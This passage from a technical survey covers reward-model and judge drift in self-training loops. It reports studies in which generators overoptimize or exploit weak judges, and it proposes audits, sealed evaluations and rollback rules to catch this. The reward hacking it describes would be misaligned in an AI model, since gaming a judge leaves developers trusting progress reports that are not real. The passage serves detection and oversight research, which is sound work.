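Whether training could recover from an early mistake depended on where the generator started each round. Restarting from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable. When each round continued from the latest generator, the generator overoptimized again in the second round, and its average score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds despite new labels. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, meaning that the generator's answers had become too uniform for further training to improve them.

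A compromise was to start each round partway between the previous round's starting weights and its final weights:

$$\theta^{\text{start}}_k = (1-\eta)\,\theta^{\text{start}}_{k-1} + \eta\,\theta^{\text{end}}_{k-1}$$

With η = 0 the generator always restarts from the original model, and with η = 1 it continues from the latest one. Intermediate values produced steady improvement on average, but runs that had overoptimized severely still didn't recover. Restarting discards whatever the generator learned, so later rounds benefit only from a better reward model.

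Each round of this experiment added 1,000 comparisons labelled by a large reward model that the generator never trained against. A closed loop has no such labeller, and by the calculation above, its own verdicts can't replace one. The reward model also labelled consistently. Human labels would be noisier, so a developer would probably need more of them to restore the judge's accuracy to the same level.

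### A judge that the loop cannot influence

*Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studies how a self-training loop decides, at the end of each round, whether to keep the new model or return to the old one. The experiments used simulated robot arms and self-driving systems. The loop's own judge selected the training examples, and a second evaluator, called a sealed judge, scored every version under conditions hidden from the training process.

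They split the amount by which a loop overstates its progress into two parts:

$$\text{reported gain} - \text{sealed gain} = \underbrace{(\text{reported gain} - \text{true gain on the loop's data})}_{\text{judge error}} + \underbrace{(\text{true gain on the loop's data} - \text{sealed gain})}_{\text{transfer gap}}$$

A better judge reduces the first part. The second part is real improvement on the loop's own test cases that doesn't carry over to others, and no judge can detect that it doesn't carry over if it evaluates only those cases.

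The robot arm had to put groceries in a basket, and a classifier judged each attempt from the last camera frames. In runs where the classifier filtered the attempts, it accepted an average of 5% of failures in the first round. That rate later varied, peaking at 32% in the sixth round. In one round it accepted 65 of 196 failures. In the examples that Huang and colleagues show, the gripper still held the can at the edge of the basket, which looks much like success. A copy of the classifier frozen before the loop gave these failures scores of at least 0.95, so the weakness was there from the start and the robot's new behaviour exposed it.

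Retraining the classifier each round on its own labels for the latest attempts created a different error. In one run, some rounds of collected attempts contained no failures, so the classifier learned only from successes. In three rounds, it then accepted failures by the next version of the robot, although the frozen copy rejected them. Elsewhere retraining made little difference. Using the frozen copy would have changed 7 of 114 decisions and would not have changed which model any run kept.

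The table counts decisions over five rounds per run. "Kept although worse" means the sealed judge scored the new version below the old one.

| System and deciding judge | Versions kept | Kept although worse | Confirmed gains discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, loop's classifier | 13 of 45 | 1 | 3 |
| Robot arm, true success on the loop's test cases | 13 of 45 | 0 | 1 |
| Driving, loop's critic | 3 of 30 | 3 | 0 |

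All three bad decisions in driving came from a critic that had been learning from its own preferences. A version retrained on true scores from outside the loop kept none of its candidates. In the first round, the retrained critic still overstated progress, but by less than the self-updated critic (0.045 compared with 0.095, on a scale from 0 to 1).

The remaining problem was that gains on the loop's own test frames did not transfer to other recordings. In runs that started from a stronger driving model, new versions gained about 0.05 on those test frames but lost 0.075 to 0.107 in Boston, a city absent from the training data. They also lost 0.038 to 0.064 on new recordings from the training cities, so the unfamiliar city explains only part of the drop. Even a judge that scored the loop's test frames perfectly would have kept 8 of 15 versions, and all 8 were worse in Boston.

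Outside testing can reject real improvements. In a driving loop where gains did carry over, the score rose from 0.638 to 0.649 when the critic chose which versions to keep, to 0.674 when the sealed judge chose, and to 0.689 when the choice was based on true scores on the loop's own frames. The sealed test discarded every version it couldn't confirm, and it was too strict to confirm the small later improvements.

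The error rates are weak evidence about language models, whose judges are usually far more capable than an image classifier retrained on a few hundred attempts. But the same kinds of errors can arise there. A language model judge can also have weaknesses that only a later generator's answers reveal, and a judge retrained only on accepted answers would lack examples of what to reject. A similar transfer gap can appear when a generator truly improves on its training prompts but not on the requests users send. An answer key for the training prompts can't detect this gap.

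### Refreshing the judge when progress stalls

*Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) introduces VeriFine, which alternates between improving the generator and improving the judge. The generator is a driving model that explains its decisions in words, and the judge grades those explanations against a list of criteria. This task is closer to judging text than the robot experiments were.

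VeriFine checks progress on 2,134 scenarios with a separate evaluator that stays fixed and compares each explanation with human-checked annotations. Write ΔP for the latest change in that evaluator's score and ΔR for the change in the score from the judge used in training. The system refreshes the judge when P stops rising or when

$$G = |\Delta R - \Delta P|$$

becomes large, which means that the judge sees a change that the fixed evaluator doesn't. Software then selects cases where the judge is uncertain or inconsistent, or where its verdict matters most. It deliberately includes both good and bad explanations, which should prevent the kind of failure that blinded the robot's classifier.

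Human experts score these cases, and an AI agent revises the judge's criteria until the judge's agreement with the experts stops improving. The agent then returns the disputed cases to the experts, who can correct the judge or change their own scores. Old cases stay in the collection so the agent can check that a new revision hasn't undone an earlier one. Claude Opus 5 is the judge that applies the criteria, and a small model learns to imitate it because calling a large model during training would be slow and expensive.

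After the first round, the small judge's scores correlated at 0.72 with human scores on the first set of test cases. On a later set of harder cases, the correlation was only 0.07, so the judge was nearly useless there. After the refresh, it rose to 0.74 on the same harder cases. The later set came from situations the system already handled poorly, so 0.07 probably understates how well the old judge did on ordinary cases.

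The generator's score on separate test scenarios rose from 60.6 to 67.3 in the first round, then to 70.6 in the second and 71.6 in the third. Each round started from the same base model and used the same amount of training, an approach that Wolf and colleagues' results support, so the later gains came from better judging and better selection of training data. The first two refreshes took modest human effort, using 612 selected scenarios. However, the final scores come from the fixed evaluator, which is itself a model and has a correlation of 0.82 with human scores.

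Developers can also refresh a prompted judge by rewriting its instructions, which is cheaper than retraining it. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) compared two schedules for rewriting the prompt, using streams of 500 conversation turns with an online shop's chatbot. One schedule rewrote it after fixed, lengthening intervals, starting at turns 20, 50 and 95, and the other rewrote it whenever recent errors passed a threshold. Rewriting restored accuracy after the researchers changed the mix of cases, but no schedule or rewriting method was best for both of the judges they tested. Every turn came with an immediate human score, which is much better feedback than a deployed system would get.

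### Tracking the gap between reward and truth

If a judge's scores are true probabilities, drift becomes easier to see. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested a frozen judge made by their own company, FuturixAI. It has 26 billion parameters and outputs the probability p that an answer is correct, without writing a critique. They adjusted that probability with

$$r = \sigma\big(a\,\mathrm{logit}(p)+b\big)$$

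and chose a and b once, using 1,024 labelled answers written by other models. If the adjustment works, about 80% of answers with a reward of 0.8 are correct, and the average reward equals the generator's accuracy. A developer can then subtract one from the other on a labelled sample.

Qwen3-1.7B was trained for 100 steps on competition mathematics, with an answer key used to measure accuracy but not to set the reward. The judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout, so the judge was slightly strict and didn't become more generous. Accuracy on 500 test problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when the answer key set the reward and 72.8% when rewards were random.

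The result was weaker in a second run, on 1,758 problems that the generator usually got wrong. The average reward was 0.28, but the true accuracy was 0.17. Agnihotri and Kapoor had fitted a and b to problems of mixed difficulty, so the same adjustment made the rewards too high when 83% of the answers were wrong. Reward hacking doesn't seem to have been the cause, because the share of wrong answers that the judge marked correct stayed at 9% to 10%. A gap between reward and accuracy can therefore come from a change of prompts as well as from an exploited judge. To tell these causes apart, a developer needs to keep the mix of prompts constant and watch how the gap changes.

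The run lasted 100 steps, while in several of the reward-hacking experiments described earlier, the scores began to diverge only after several hundred. The judge also had about 15 times as many parameters as the generator. This form of calibration has no effect on DPO, because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

### Checkable tasks as an anchor for open-ended ones

Large developers have tried to get outside evidence without collecting human labels every round. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model of about a trillion parameters, built by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, that judges its own answers to open-ended requests. Moonshot first trained K2 as a judge on a mix of public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, K2 writes several answers to each request, compares them in pairs and ranks them. Its criteria include general values for the assistant,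 rules meant to prevent reward hacking, and instructions that human annotators wrote for particular kinds of request.

K2 also trains on tasks with checkable results, and Moonshot keeps updating the judge using K2's latest answers to those tasks, so the judge's training data changes along with the generator. The company's Kimi website gives mathematics and competition coding as examples of checkable tasks, and a research report as something software can't normally verify. Moonshot expects a judge corrected on mathematics to also become better at judging reports.

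Later systems have kept parts of this design. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, DeepSeek-V4 no longer uses a separate reward model that outputs a single score. Instead, the generator grades answers against written criteria. They describe Kimi K3's judge as an agent that writes the criteria, then runs a tournament of paired comparisons. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists GLM-5 and Qwen3 among other large models that use similar criteria in training or data preparation, but notes that companies only partially document these methods.

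Some judging skills plausibly carry over from mathematics to other tasks. Checking mathematics can teach a judge to notice contradictions, follow grading instructions and distrust a confident tone, but not to tell which of two stories is more moving. It could also make the judge overrate long essays, if the judge learns that detailed working usually means a correct answer.

K2's results don't show whether updating its judge from checkable tasks helped. In July 2025, K2 ranked fifth on a public leaderboard where people vote between anonymous answers, and first among open models, with more than 3,000 votes. That is independent evidence that K2 gave good answers, but all of its training contributed to the result, and the technical report includes no comparison with a version whose judge didn't receive those updates.

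Agnihotri and Kapoor came closer to testing transfer, though only between subjects with known answers. They applied the adjustment fitted on mathematics to general knowledge, instruction following, graduate-level science and code, and it reduced the judge's calibration error on all four. When they used the same underlying model's token probabilities instead, the mathematics adjustment increased the error on all four. The better judge was still overconfident on code, where only 74% of the answers it rated above 0.9 were correct, compared with 87% in mathematics. It read the programs without running them, so practice in judging mathematics might not have helped.

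A direct test would start with two copies of the same judge and update only one on checkable tasks. Both would then rank the current generator's answers to open-ended requests, and people who didn't know which copy had produced which ranking would compare the same answers. Repeating this over several rounds would show whether any benefit from the update lasts. *TASTE* gives some reason to expect little benefit, since models that did very well on other tests were close to chance at choosing between research proposals.

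When part of a task is checkable, developers can also limit how much the judge affects the reward. In one variant in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, the judge ranks only programs that received the same verdict from the tests and adds a small bonus. If passing programs earn 1 and failing ones 0, a bonus of up to 0.15 can't lift a failing program above a passing one. This prevents the judge from overriding the tests, but its rankings of passing programs can still drift.

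### A check at the end of every round

These experiments suggest a routine that a developer can run after each update. Before the first round, the developer sets aside prompts that the loop will never train on and arranges an external check for them, such as an answer key, executed tests or human labels. After every round:

1. Draw new prompts from this reserve and have the current generator write several answers to each, using the same settings as in training.
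2. Run the external check and the judge on every answer. Calculate discrimination separately for each prompt that has both correct and wrong answers, then average the results. Otherwise a judge can look good merely by telling easy prompts from hard ones.
3. Subtract the generator's accuracy from the share of answers that the judge accepts, and see whether the difference has grown.
4. Compare the new generator with the last one kept, on the same prompts, and use the table to decide.

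| True quality | State of the judge | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Discrimination clearly above zero | Continue |
| Higher | Discrimination near zero | Keep the generator, refresh the judge |
| Unchanged | Discrimination clearly above zero, acceptance steady | Stop, or try harder prompts |
| Unchanged | Discrimination falling, or acceptance rising without accuracy | Roll back, refresh the judge |
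| Lower | Any | Roll back and look for the cause |
| Unclear | Any | Test more answers, and roll back if it stays unclear |

Rolling back the generator removes the exploit but leaves the judge's weakness in place. The generator may well find the exploit again if it trains against the same judge, so the judge has to be refreshed first. The refresh data should include answers the judge wrongly accepted, correct answers for contrast, and the labels from earlier rounds.

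The third step has to change when the judge only ranks answers within a group. *Rubric Curriculum RL* favours such rankings because a score can rise without the answers improving, while a win rate depends only on their order. But every comparison produces one win and one loss, so the group's average win rate is always one half and can't reveal drift. The judge can instead compare new answers with a stored set from an earlier round, and the external check can compare the same pairs.

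The outside result also has to determine which models are kept. Huang and colleagues recorded the sealed score in every run, but the runs that used the loop's own judge to choose models still kept worse ones.

Developers who look at the results repeatedly and stop as soon as they look good will approve some models by luck. Huang and colleagues use a test that allows for this. For each test case i, let d_i be the new model's score minus the old one's. An imaginary gambler bets against the claim that the average gain is m, and after t cases has multiplied the starting money by

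$$K_t(m) = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1+\lambda_i(d_i-m)\big)$$

The gambler sets each stake λ_i using only earlier results. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting money is at most 5%. The test rules out every value of m at which the gambler reaches that amount, and the new model passes once zero and all negative values are ruled out. The full version splits the money between bets on a larger gain and bets on a smaller one.

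If a new generator corrects the old one's answer on 12% of questions and spoils it on 6%, the real gain is 6 percentage points, but the test needs about 360 questions to confirm it, even with the best constant stake. Small samples can also look more convincing than they are. When Huang and colleagues tested two versions of a driving system on a real van, the newer one got further along a curved route in all six pairs of drives. But the test's range for the average gain, as a share of the route, ran from −0.50 to +0.57.

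### What 128 answers can detect

The experiment with a hidden answer check used samples of 128 questions to measure how often the judge accepted wrong answers. An audit of 128 answers is cheap, but its precision depends on how many of them are correct. With n_c correct and n_w wrong answers, the standard error of discrimination is

$$\mathrm{SE}(D)=\sqrt{\frac{T(1-T)}{n_c}+\frac{F(1-F)}{n_w}}$$

where T and F are the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates. For a judge with T = 0.9 and F = 0.6, so that D is 0.3, the approximate 95% margins are:

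| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Margin around D |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 102 | ±0.15 |
| 64 | 64 | ±0.14 |
| 115 | 13 | ±0.27 |
| 122 | 6 | ±0.40 |

The audit therefore becomes less informative as the generator improves, because few wrong answers remain to test the judge on. With 6 wrong answers, the audit can't distinguish a discrimination of 0.3 from zero. The developer can check more answers until they find enough wrong ones, or choose harder prompts. Several answers to one prompt also tend to share the same mistake. The margins treat answers as independent, so 32 prompts with four answers each give less information than the table suggests.

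If the generator is right 20% of the time, two audits of this size would have about a 90% chance of detecting a collapse like the one in the hidden answer check, where discrimination fell from 0.31 to 0.06. They would have only about a 15% chance of detecting a drop from 0.3 to 0.2. Raising that chance to 80% would take more than 1,100 answers per audit.

Open-ended tasks need even larger samples because human labels contain errors. Suppose a judge picks the better of two answers 65% of the time, and the human label is right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. The two then agree on

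$$0.65\times0.80+0.35\times0.20=59\%$$

of pairs. With 128 pairs, the margin is about 8.5 points, so the audit barely separates this judge from a coin toss. If the judge and the raters share a bias, such as a liking for long answers, they will agree more often than this and the judge will look better than it is.

Slow drift is the hardest to catch. If discrimination falls by 0.05 each round, comparing each audit with the previous one will almost always miss the decline. By the sixth audit the total drop is 0.25, and comparing that audit with the first would detect it about two times in three. The developer should therefore keep the first audit as the baseline for the whole run. Fitting a trend to all six audits would use the same labels more efficiently.
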